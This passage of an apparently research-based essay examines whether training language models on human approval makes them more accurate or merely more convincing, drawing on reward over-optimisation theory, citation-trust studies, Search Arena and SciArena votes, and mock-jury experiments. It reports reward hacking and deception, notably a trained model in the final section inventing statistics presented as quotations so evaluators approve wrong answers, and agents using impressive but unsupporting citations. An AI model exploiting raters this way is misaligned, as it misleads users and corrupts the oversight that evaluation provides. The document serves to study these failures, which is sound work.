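The score rises in every row, and so do the cues, by about the same amount. Accuracy falls only if the correlation ρ is below −0.5. In general, the threshold is −aσq/(bσc). With equal weights, accuracy can fall only if cues vary more than accuracy does, because a correlation cannot be lower than −1.

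The weak conclusion requires only that cues carry some weight in the score and vary at least partly independently of accuracy. The score also becomes less informative about accuracy as selection proceeds. With ρ = 0, its correlation with accuracy is 0.45 among all candidates, but only about 0.22 among the winning answers to different questions of the same kind.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern, in which the measure loses its correlation with the goal but the goal keeps improving, "benign". Their proof assumes that the goal varies more than the discrepancy between goal and measure. That is not true in this example, but the formula above gives the same result when ρ is zero. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts an outcome as reward hacking only if the true reward ends up below that of the original policy. By that test, the example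 does not involve reward hacking, even though cues account for four-fifths of the rise in the score.

### How accuracy could still fall

The model uses one correlation, ρ, for all questions, but real questions differ. On questions like the Red Bull one, ρ could be strongly negative even if it is positive on average. Average accuracy can then rise while accuracy on those questions falls.

The assumption of normal distributions also matters, because they make extreme values very rare. If the distribution of cues has a heavy tail instead, a few candidates will look extraordinarily convincing, and with enough candidates, one of these will usually win on its cues alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that when the discrepancy between measure and goal has a heavier tail than the goal, the two can be negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options, so that pushing the measure further does harm.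 With normal distributions, they found only a very weak effect. By their rule of thumb for heavy tails, selecting the top 1% of options, which is almost what best-of-64 selection does, is safe only if the correlation between measure and goal is about 0.99995.

How closely real reward scores follow a normal distribution is partly an empirical question. In experiments reported in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), reward optimisation behaved much like using noisy comparisons to choose among independent normal draws. But Shapira and colleagues found that reward scores for agreeing answers and correcting answers could be skewed differently. When they are, the average scores may not predict which kind of answer strong selection favours.

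Several other simplifications could push the result either way. The model treats accuracy as a matter of degree, but a literal claim is either true or false. It also assumes that cues have a linear effect on approval, whereas a rater might become suspicious of an answer that sounds too certain. Finally, it describes a single round of selection from a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning changes the agent itself, so later answers may contain cues that the original agent never produced, or may become so alike that selection has little effect.

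Finally, the model equates the reward score with the raters' approval. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: whether an answer is correct, how people rate it, and the score that training actually optimises. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when the score diverges from the ratings. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first, then fell with further optimisation while the smaller models' scores kept rising, an effect called reward-model over-optimisation.

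For best-of-n selection, Gao and colleagues' results fit the formula R = d(α − βd), where R is the gain in the gold score and d measures how far selection has moved the answers from those of the original model. The coefficient α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the rate at which errors reduce it, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot produce such a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep favoring longer answers well after the extra length has stopped helping.

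That experiment supports the idea that the goal itself can fall, but its "gold" standard was another model's scores, not the truth. Gao and colleagues say it leaves out the separate problem that people may choose answers that only appear to be what they want. If an agent exploits the reward model's mistakes, developers can discover this by collecting new ratings, because its answers eventually look worse to people. But new ratings will show an improvement if the agent is exploiting the raters' own mistakes.

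More data helps with only one of these problems. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the highest achievable gain in the gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so each tenfold increase in data added less than the one before. Extra comparisons make the reward model better at predicting what raters prefer, including any preference for confident wording.

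## What citations do to the ratings of answers

If raters are more likely to approve an answer because it has citations, a reward model trained on their judgments will score cited answers higher whether or not the citations support the claim. GopherCite's format gave some protection against this, because raters read the quotation itself and rarely approved an answer paired with a random sentence. Many current agents show only a numbered link, so a reader has to open the page to check whether it supports the answer.

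### Irrelevant and broken links

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues built a question-answering website and recruited 303 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each participant asked ten questions of their own and received answers from ChatGPT, cut to three sentences. One group saw no citations, while the others saw one or five per answer. Some participants got links to the top Google results for the answer, and others got links picked at random from earlier participants' questions. All participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

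Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first citation accounted for most of the gain, and the difference between one and five citations was not significant. The whole effect was small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

The result for random citations is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In a regression that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, citations added 0.39 points, but making them random took away 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13 over no citations. Ding and colleagues conclude that random citations also raise trust, but they report no overall test of that gain. Their regression also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the differences look more certain than they are.

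The 0.27-point penalty is odd because participants rarely saw the web addresses behind the citations. Citations appeared as bare numerals, such as [1], and the address showed only when a participant moved the mouse over one, which happened for about 10% of cited answers. In the other 90%, a random citation looked exactly like a relevant one. For hovering to explain the whole penalty, trust would have had to fall by nearly three points each time someone uncovered an irrelevant address, but answers with random citations that participants had checked still averaged 7.55. Some of the penalty may just reflect chance differences between the groups.

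In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested the same question more cleanly with a larger experiment. They showed 4,927 people, representative of US adults, real answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules. Some participants saw the answers with reference links and others without. For those who saw links, Li and Aral randomised whether the references were accurate or were invented, broken or otherwise invalid. Participants rated each answer on five statements, for example that it was accurate or complete.

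References significantly raised trust in the answer and willingness to share it, and invalid references raised them as much as valid ones. The increase was larger among people without a college degree and among those who had not worked in technology. It was significant for the questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, but not for the other six.

An invalid link provides no evidence, so its effect on trust must come from its appearance. Links therefore probably also raise approval of false answers, at least when nobody opens them. Neither experiment tested this directly, because neither compared true and false answers. To show that links are a persuasive cue in the strict sense, researchers would have to add the same links to true and false answers and measure how much approval of each rises.

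### How often people check

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42% of participants who saw citations hovered over at least one during the session. Among those shown five citations per answer, 59 of 101 did so, compared with 24 of 96 among those shown one. Hovering only reveals an address, so participants probably read sources for fewer than 10% of answers.

People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose sources they checked. Ding and colleagues expected this, because they define trust partly as willingness not to monitor, and people who doubt an answer have more reason to look at its sources. The researchers did not assign anyone to check, so the result does not establish that checking lowers trust. Finding an irrelevant link did not noticeably reduce people's trust in later answers.

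Li and Aral found that adding references to AI answers increased both clicks and time spent on the results. But people who trusted the answers more clicked more and spent less time on the results. A click is therefore a poor sign of scrutiny, since a user may open a link because the answer looks good and close it without looking for the claim.

These participants behaved roughly as ordinary users do. Raters paid to assess evidence would presumably check more often if the instructions allowed it, but GopherCite's raters were asked not to use outside tools.

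### Votes in Search Arena

Search Arena provides evidence from people who wanted answers to their own questions. Users compare two answers with clickable citations, and can choose the one they prefer, declare a tie, or mark both as bad. By May 2025, 11,650 people in 136 countries had used it.

Miroyan and colleagues examined what winning answers had in common by adding terms for differences between the two answers, such as the number of citations, to the formula that reward models use. The coefficient was 0.209 for citation count and 0.334 for length. If one unit on their normalised scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer with one standard deviation more citations would win about 55% of the time against an otherwise equal one, and an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 58% of the time.

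Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the page cited for it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so users seemed to reward both about equally. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. In their summary for the platform, they write that references make an answer feel credible even if users don't click them.

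These figures are correlations, and at least three other things could contribute to them. Longer answers contain more claims and therefore more citations of both kinds, and it is unclear whether the citation estimates control for length. Models with more search results also cited more pages, and the wider search may itself have improved their answers. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its comparisons when it had more search results and 57.6% when it had fewer. The "irrelevant" group also included citations to tangentially related pages and citations for claims that went slightly beyond their source, which a reader might still find useful.

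Extra citations had the largest effect when users asked for an analysis and no significant effect when they wanted practical guidance, such as help with debugging. With the number of citations held constant, users slightly favoured answers that cited technical sites, blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia, the one source that GopherCite's raters had to assume was always correct. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or not current enough.

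### Researchers as voters

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same voting method to scientific questions. Both models in a comparison work from the same 30 passages from scientific papers, and software removes distinctive formatting from their answers. In the first phase, the voters were 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour's training. The platform later opened to other users, and the analysis covers 20,832 votes in all.

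| Feature of the answer | Coefficient in Search Arena | Coefficient in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Included above |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

SciArena's voters barely responded to the number of citations, and they penalised ones that did not support the answer.

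*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons in which both answers had citations and the researchers judging them, who could open the sources, had picked a winner. The analysis controlled for length, the amount of unique content, and differences between language models and between subjects. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.3). An answer with one standard deviation more diversity of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win, though the interval only just excludes zero.

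Hou and colleagues measure citation diversity with Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2. Citing each of those papers twice doubles the count but leaves diversity at 2, while eight citations to eight different papers give a diversity of 3. The negative effect of citation count, with diversity held constant, therefore largely means that answers are rated lower when they cite the same papers repeatedly. Adding a new source increases both count and diversity, so the two effects partly cancel out.

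A much smaller dataset, ResearchQA, gave similar results. In 169 comparisons judged by people with PhD-level training, greater diversity raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points and a higher count lowered it by 6.5. The judges also penalised answers by 10.1 points when the citations did not match the reference list, an error they could spot without opening a source.

### Why the results differ

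Studies of citation count disagree partly because they hold different things constant. Using votes from the same platform, Zhao and colleagues found that citation count had a slightly positive effect, while Hou and colleagues found a negative one. The main difference is probably that Hou and colleagues separated new sources from repeated ones. Nobody has published the same analysis for Search Arena, where the coefficient of 0.209 may reflect a preference for both varied sources and longer answers.

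The platforms also differ in what an extra citation means. In Search Arena, each model does its own search, so more citations can be a sign of more thorough research. In SciArena, both models start from the same passages, so an extra citation more often reflects only a choice about how to write the answer. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, going from no citations to one raised trust, but going from one to five hardly raised it further. Every answer in the analysis by Hou and colleagues had at least one citation, so that analysis could not have detected the effect of having any citations rather than none.

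None of this easily explains why irrelevant citations helped in Search Arena and hurt in SciArena. The most likely reason is expertise. SciArena's voters are researchers, who may know a cited paper or realise from its title that it cannot support the claim. In Li and Aral's experiment, references had a larger effect on people without a college degree, which fits this explanation, although general education is not the same as knowing the subject. Access to sources is a weaker explanation, because Search Arena's users could open the links too. SciArena's voters may have opened links more often, but neither analysis relates votes to whether the voter opened a source.

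Some of the contrast could also come from measurement, because different AI models labelled the citations in the two datasets, and Zhao and colleagues grouped irrelevant citations with contradicting ones. Researchers' preferences also vary. Length made no significant difference in the SciArena analysis, but one standard deviation more length raised the chance of winning by 21 points in ResearchQA. Settling the role of expertise would require showing experts and lay people the same answers, with the same good and bad citations.

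The Search Arena result is more worrying for training because GopherCite's raters were also mostly lay people, although they saw quotations instead of bare links. The evidence that unsupported citations raise approval is strongest for lay people who see only links, and much weaker for people who read the passage or know the field.

### AI judges that cannot open the sources

Hou and colleagues also gave the comparisons to four openly available language models. They prompted the models to assess relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations, but the models had only the two answers and could not look up the sources. Three were general-purpose models, and the fourth, Skywork, was trained specifically to judge answers. The table shows how much an answer's chance of winning a SciArena comparison changed, in percentage points, with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

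| Judge | Diversity of sources | Number of citations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | +1.4 (not significant) | +11.1 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | −0.4 (not significant) | +9.4 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (not significant) |

All four judges favoured varied sources more strongly than the researchers did, though they could not check any of them. The judges disagreed with each other on citation count, so a developer who changes the judge may also change how many citations the agent learns to produce. In ResearchQA, none of the AI judges significantly penalised citations that did not match the reference list.

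In a further test, Hou and colleagues changed one answer's reference list but not its text. Giving the references wrong years or scrambling the words in their titles made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer that answer. Strangely, a wrong year in the past lowered the preference more than an impossible year in the future. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles no longer matched their links, would do the most harm to a user who tried to check the answer, but it lowered the preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges.

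AI judges also respond to claims of authority. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier research in which fake references swayed both human and AI judges. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers attached labels to answers to ELI5 questions, and GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as written by an expert over those labelled simply as human.

People and models differ on which statements need a citation. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people to choose which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. People most often chose medical statements. The best of 11 models matched their choices 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Compared with people, most models more often chose sentences that Wikipedia's editors had marked "citation needed", and all of them less often chose sentences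 with numbers. Only one person judged each pair, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between people.

OpenAI's o3, the best AI judge that Zhao and colleagues tested, agreed with the researchers' votes on overall quality 65% of the time. In a separate check, a second expert in a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time. o3 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

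Hou and colleagues recommend giving AI judges tools to open the cited documents. This would let a judge detect a swapped link or an irrelevant page, but it might not stop the judge from deferring to authority. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two AI judges that inspected a database after an agent had moved its contents. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also seen a false warning attributed to an expert, and it gave the agent a failing grade despite its own inspection.

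## What jurors notice in expert testimony

It is hard to tell from votes on cited answers whether voters responded to how good the evidence was or how good it looked, because better answers may also have more impressive citations. Similarly, in a real trial, an expert with a distinguished career may also have done better research, so a jury that believes the expert could be responding to the career or the research. Usually nobody can check afterwards whether the verdict was correct.

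Psychologists get around this with mock juries. They write several versions of a fictional trial that differ only in a few details, such as whether the expert's research is flawed and what credentials the expert has. The versions cover every combination of these details. The researchers give each participant one version at random and compare the judgments. If people who read a version with flawed research trust the expert less, by more than chance would explain, the flaw caused the difference. Researchers can also test whether credentials act as a persuasive cue by checking whether they help flawed research as much as sound research.

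The researchers made up the research, so they know which of it is sound. But a badly designed study can still reach a true conclusion, so these experiments test whether people can tell good support from bad, not whether they believe what is true.

### Noticing a fact and seeing a flaw

McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, gave 223 jury-eligible Californians a 16-page summary of a trial in which a ten-year-old girl had accused her stepfather of sexual abuse. A psychologist testified for the defence about his own study of how misleading questions affect children's memories. In that study, 200 children had a medical check-up, and a research assistant later questioned them about it.

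In the sound version, half the children got neutral questions and half got misleading ones. Both sets covered the same mix of central and minor details, and the assistant did not know the study's purpose. Three other versions each had one flaw.

| Flaw | What the expert described | Why it matters | Participants who recalled this fact | Rated below the sound study? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing control group | Every child got misleading questions | The children might have made as many mistakes with neutral questions | 93% | Yes |
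| Confound (two things differ at once) | Neutral questions covered central details, misleading ones covered minor details | Minor details may just be harder to remember | 86% | No |
| Experimenter bias | The assistant knew what result the psychologist expected | The assistant might have steered the children towards it | 90% | No |

Participants rated the evidence on whether it was valid, reliable and based on good scientific principles. Only the missing control group lowered these ratings significantly. Ratings of the other two flawed versions did not differ significantly from those of any other version, including the one without a control group, so people may have had slight doubts about them. The experiment had an 88% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

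Most participants knew the relevant fact, for example that the assistant had been told what to expect, but they did not treat it as a reason to trust the study less. McAuliff and Duckworth suggest that people need more knowledge of research methods to recognise a confound or experimenter bias than to recognise a missing control group. If so, asking people to read more carefully would not help much.

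Even the missing control group had a small effect on the ratings and no detectable effect on verdicts. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez had found the same pattern a year earlier with 248 people and a civil case about a hostile workplace. An expert for the person suing described a study of whether sexualised advertisements change how men behave towards women. In the version without a control group, every man saw sexualised advertisements. In the confounded version, one woman interviewed the men who had seen them and a different woman interviewed the rest. In the third flawed version, the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen. Participants again gave lower ratings only to the study without a control group, and verdicts again stayed the same.

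People do not always catch a missing control group either. McAuliff and Duckworth describe two other experiments, one in which only people who enjoy thinking hard caught it, and one in which only people who had heard an opposing expert discuss the study's methods did. In a US survey cited in Hans's *Juries Judging Science* (2025), only 60% of adults could identify the value of a control group.

McAuliff and Duckworth also varied whether the study had appeared in a prestigious peer-reviewed journal. Publication made no overall difference to ratings of the evidence. It had an effect only when the study lacked a control group, in which case it made people think the defendant more likely to be guilty. The expert was testifying for the defence, so publication made him less persuasive. McAuliff and Duckworth do not consider this effect robust. One earlier experiment found that publication raised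 ratings of a study's quality, and another found no such effect.

### Signs of quality that people do use

Lay people respond strongly to sample size. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave people short fictional cases, each with a summary of a study suggesting that the suspect might be innocent. On a 100-point scale, lay people's confidence in the research averaged 68 when the study had about 1,000 participants and 53 when it had about ten. In a second experiment, the gap was smaller, at 65 against 54.

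The same people put no more trust in a replication, which repeats an earlier study, or a meta-analysis, which combines many studies, than in a single original study. People with doctorates trusted them modestly more, with an average confidence of 57 for an original study, 62 for a replication and 64 for a meta-analysis. The lay participants hadn't just misunderstood the terms, since everyone had to read a glossary and answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

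Neither group gave significantly more credit for preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. Wiechert and colleagues note that preregistration does not necessarily predict whether a finding will replicate, so this may not be a mistake.

None of these features clearly affected participants' judgments of the suspect's guilt. Lay participants' average guilt ratings stayed around the middle of the scale, and those who trusted the research more did not give clearly lower ratings.

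In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, Denne, Stolzenberg and Neal (2021) found somewhat better judgment. Their mock jurors read about children who had reported abuse and then withdrawn the allegation. In different versions, an expert explained this behaviour by citing research, by describing a syndrome that a clinician had proposed without scientific evidence, or by appealing to personal experience and intuition. The jurors rated the research-based testimony as more scientific than the testimony about the syndrome. For verdicts, the researchers report that research-based testimony had an advantage only over testimony based on experience.

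Jurors can recognise some differences in the quality of expert evidence, especially when the testimony makes them obvious. An expert who admits to relying on intuition is easier to discount than one who describes a confounded experiment matter-of-factly.

### Two routes to persuasion

Psychologists often explain these results by distinguishing two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people examine the content of a message and are persuaded if the arguments seem good. On the peripheral route, they rely on shortcuts, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments. People tend to take the central route when they are motivated and able to follow the message, and the peripheral route otherwise. Some theorists think people can use both at once.

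The theory predicts that credentials matter more when testimony is hard to understand. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested this with a one-hour video of a trial in which a worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused his cancer. His expert used either plain terms such as "liver disease" or technical ones such as "hepatomegaly". Graduate students in molecular biology confirmed that the two versions conveyed the same information. The worker's expert also had either degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles or a more modest record. The opposing expert always had strong credentials and used technical language.

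| Testimony of the worker's expert | Verdicts for the worker | Average estimate of the probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials made an expert more convincing when the testimony was technical. When it was plain, the expert with modest credentials did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. The expert with strong credentials seemed to benefit from technical language, and was much less convincing when testifying in plain language.

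The experiment had only 12 to 16 people per version. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for the difference between 91% and 64%, but those percentages correspond to roughly 11 of 12 people and 10 of 16. The same kind of test gives about 0.18 for those counts, so the difference in verdicts could easily be chance. The probability estimates are stronger evidence for the predicted pattern, but they also come from few people, who watched one actor's performance in a trial without cross-examination.

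### Experience, degrees and good explanations

In the United States, the National Institute of Justice funded larger experiments on forensic science, such as fingerprint or bite mark comparison. *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (Koehler, Saks and colleagues, 2016) varied whether scientists had tested the method, how experienced the examiner was, and how sophisticated the technology was. The examiner's background and experience strongly and consistently affected how strong people thought the evidence was.

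In *Study of Juror Judgments*, a summary of a wider project, Martin and Moore (2018) report that an examiner's experience appeared to influence jurors more than scientific validation of the method did, although it did not seem to change verdicts. This is worrying because an examiner can use an unreliable method for decades without discovering the mistakes.

Another experiment in the project tested how jurors respond when an expert admits that the analysis may contain errors. The admission weakened bite-mark evidence but made fingerprint evidence more credible. The project's lead researcher suspected that people already trusted fingerprints more. If so, admitting uncertainty can increase trust in a method people already believe in, whether or not the analysis is correct.

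The more recent *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025) reports three mock-jury studies, with 1,853 participants in total, in which an expert testified about DNA left by touch. The researchers varied whether the expert had a doctorate or a bachelor's degree, had personally handled the evidence, and was a man or a woman. None of these consistently affected verdicts. The only consistent predictor was how satisfying participants found the explanation, which predicted how expert the witness seemed and, through that, the verdict.

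The findings may conflict partly because earlier researchers often changed several credentials at once. Cooper and colleagues, for instance, changed the expert's universities, publications and professional positions together. A long list of credentials could sway people even if a single degree does not.

A satisfying explanation is part of the message, but it may not be correct. Gittings and colleagues define satisfaction as the feeling of having received a good explanation, whether or not knowledgeable people would agree. In the third study they also varied the expert's confidence, clarity and fluency, which an agent can learn to produce without knowing more about the subject. Much of the evidence is correlational, so people may rate an explanation as more satisfying because they already believe the expert.

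People's existing opinions have a similar effect. In an experiment that Hans describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. Greater scientific literacy does not reliably prevent this bias, and in one study of views on climate change, it was associated with more biased judgments.

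### Credentials in group discussion

Juries discuss a case before deciding, and discussion can change how they use credentials. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) had people hear two opposing experts, one with strong research and one with weak. A lawyer questioned the experts about matters such as their credentials. For half of the participants, the questioning also covered flaws in the weaker research. The researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the expert with the stronger research.

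Individuals did better when the questioning covered the flaws, and people who enjoy thinking hard also did better. Less expectedly, groups were more likely to reach the accurate verdict when jurors who already favoured the stronger expert talked more about credentials and other peripheral matters relative to the research. Salerno and colleagues argue that such comments helped win over jurors who could not follow the science.

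A persuasive cue can therefore spread a correct judgment as well as an incorrect one. In that experiment, though, the cue favoured accuracy when people who had already judged the research correctly used it. A dialogue agent that chooses impressive sources to win approval may not have made any such judgment.

### Evidence from real juries

Hans gives a more favourable view of jurors, based partly on research into real trials. Arizona lets jurors submit questions to witnesses, and researchers collected the questions from 50 civil trials, along with videotapes of the juries' deliberations. Of 257 questions to experts, only 5.8% concerned credentials or experience. A third were about causation, and others asked about the basis for the expert's conclusions. In deliberation, jurors considered credentials, but they also worked through what the experts had said, and those who understood it best tended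 to explain it to the others.

This is good evidence that jurors engage with content, but weaker evidence that credentials do not influence them, because lawyers normally present an expert's credentials at the start and jurors have little need to ask about them. A juror can also ask a sensible question about causation and still fail to recognise a confound.

Researchers have also asked judges how they would have decided cases that went to a jury. In a classic study, judge and jury agreed in 78% of both criminal and civil cases. They agreed no less often in complex trials, where one would expect less agreement if confusion led juries to make many mistakes. But a judge who makes the same errors as a jury will also agree with it, so the agreement rate depends partly on how well judges evaluate science.

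The legal scholar Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials individually and considered 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. Hans attributes the problems in the other two mainly to the lawyers and the court, including confusing verdict forms. In a trial over asbestos, the plaintiffs' expert said that the lung disease asbestosis gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that its course varies, and the jury awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. The jurors had listened to the content of the testimony, but they went wrong because nobody gave them the information that would have corrected it, just as a rater can be misled by a cherry-picked quotation without its context.

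Discussion helps with some misunderstandings. In *Science in the Jury Box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues tested mock jurors on mitochondrial DNA evidence. Participants understood the biology moderately well, and better after deliberating. According to Hans, people with less education gained the most.

The two bodies of research are less opposed than they appear. Jurors often try to follow the science and usually understand enough to reach a reasonable verdict. They have more trouble when a claim depends on a methodological point that nobody has explained. Researchers can rarely tell from real trials how often this happens, because they cannot compare how the same jury would respond to sound and flawed versions of the evidence.

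### From mock jurors to raters

Schweitzer notes in *Communicating Forensic Science* that jury simulations vary widely in their participants, materials and realism. Many participants read a summary of the case and decide without discussing it. They also know that nobody will go to prison. *Juror Characteristics and Decision Making in a Developed Coercive Control Case* cites the argument that real jurors feel a "burden of justice" that no simulation can reproduce. Reading a trial also differs from watching one, although McAuliff and Duckworth cite an experiment in which written and videotaped trials gave similar results.

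Several of these weaknesses make mock jurors a better comparison for raters than real jurors are. Wiechert and colleagues recruited people on an online platform and paid them about €2 for a 15-minute session. GopherCite's raters also came from a crowd-work platform, read short texts and faced no consequences for a wrong answer.

The difficulty of recognising methodological flaws probably carries over best to raters, because it does not seem to depend on low effort. McAuliff and Duckworth's participants remembered the facts and still missed their significance. Those mock jurors read a full description of the study, but raters may see only a short quotation that gives the finding. They can't object to a missing control group if the quotation leaves out how the study was done.

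Credentials can influence raters only when raters see them. GopherCite limited this effect by showing the page title but not the web address. Credentials have more opportunity to influence raters when an answer names a famous university or journal. Answers in any format can use technical language, and the result from Cooper and colleagues suggests that such language could make raters rely more on any credentials they see.

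People who rate alone do not get the benefits of deliberation. Developers can average several people's ratings to reduce the effect of individual slips, but averaging does not let a rater who understands the evidence explain it to the others, and it does not correct mistakes that most raters share. Raters also usually see only the evidence the agent selected, while jurors often hear from an expert on the other side.

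Raters may also be less motivated than jurors. Cooper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people listened to a message in favour of comprehensive exams for final-year students. Listeners responded to the quality of the arguments when the issue was relevant to them, but when it wasn't, they were strongly influenced by whether the message supposedly came from a national commission or a high-school class. A rater checking an answer to a stranger's question has little personal reason to care about it, although instructions, quality checks and pay might provide some motivation.

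Jurors and raters differ even more in how much work they do. Jurors consider one case, sometimes for weeks. Wiechert and colleagues gave each person at most six short cases because they worried that 12 would reduce engagement. GopherCite's super raters supplied about 294 rated pairs each, on average. If a developer pays by the item, raters also have a reason to hurry. But raters may get better with practice, which jurors don't get. None of these experiments measured which effect is stronger.

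GopherCite's raters had some advantages over jurors. They had degrees and had passed a test of how well their judgments agreed with the researchers'. They also compared two answers side by side, which can expose a weakness that is easy to miss in a single answer. Finally, they judged the evidence outside the context of a trial. Denne and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people distinguished strong evidence from weak more easily when they saw the evidence on its own than when it was part of a case.

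In a trial, a slight preference for an experienced witness may never change the verdict, and in most of these experiments it did not. But a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so it can pick up a slight preference and apply it to every answer it scores. For the same reason, even a small penalty for a missing control group would be useful in training, provided the reward model can detect the flaw. If raters do not penalise a flaw at all, the reward model cannot learn from their ratings to penalise it.

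## Experiments that measured approval and accuracy before and after training

Votes and mock-jury experiments show how people judge evidence, but they don't involve training. To find out whether training on approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing, researchers have to measure approval and accuracy before and after training. Wen and colleagues ran an early direct test of this kind in 2024.

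### Two tasks with checkable answers

Wen and colleagues needed tasks with known correct answers that a hurried person could still easily misjudge. In the reading comprehension task, each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words). The researchers kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, the model had to write a Python program to solve a given problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

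Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning them on examples, Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. For the reading questions, the reward came from one of two reward models. They trained the task-specific one on 8,525 human judgments of arguments about such passages, and the general one was trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena, a voting platform similar to Search Arena.

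For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest of the supplied tests. They based this rule on a pilot in which people had checked each program by writing an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule predicted people's verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts predicted another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and better than the program's correctness did (0.49).

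People then judged the models' answers to 250 questions on each task, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after the reinforcement learning. For the reading questions, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the text and three minutes per answer, enough time to look something up but not to read the whole passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Like the freelancers, they could not check everything, though they were not lay raters. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

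| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false approval rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the before and after rates are measured on the same questions.

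The first two rows also show where the extra approvals came from. Approving a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a right answer raises approval and lowers errors. If correctness did not change, the average of the two increases is therefore the growth in approved wrong answers, as a share of all answers. In programming this is about 14 points, which accounts for the entire rise in approval. With the general reward it is 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific reward, approved wrong answers grew by 10.8 points and approved right answers fell by 4.8, so the evaluators had become worse at telling right from wrong, not just more lenient. Their error rate of 58.5% was higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

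Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones: 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The evaluators put in no less effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on each reading answer both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

### How wrong answers became more convincing

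Wen and colleagues compared the models' answers with the evaluators' comments to see what had changed. The original reading model already invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained model invented more convincing evidence. In one argument about open-access journals, which are free to read, it presented made-up statistics as quotations from the passage. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

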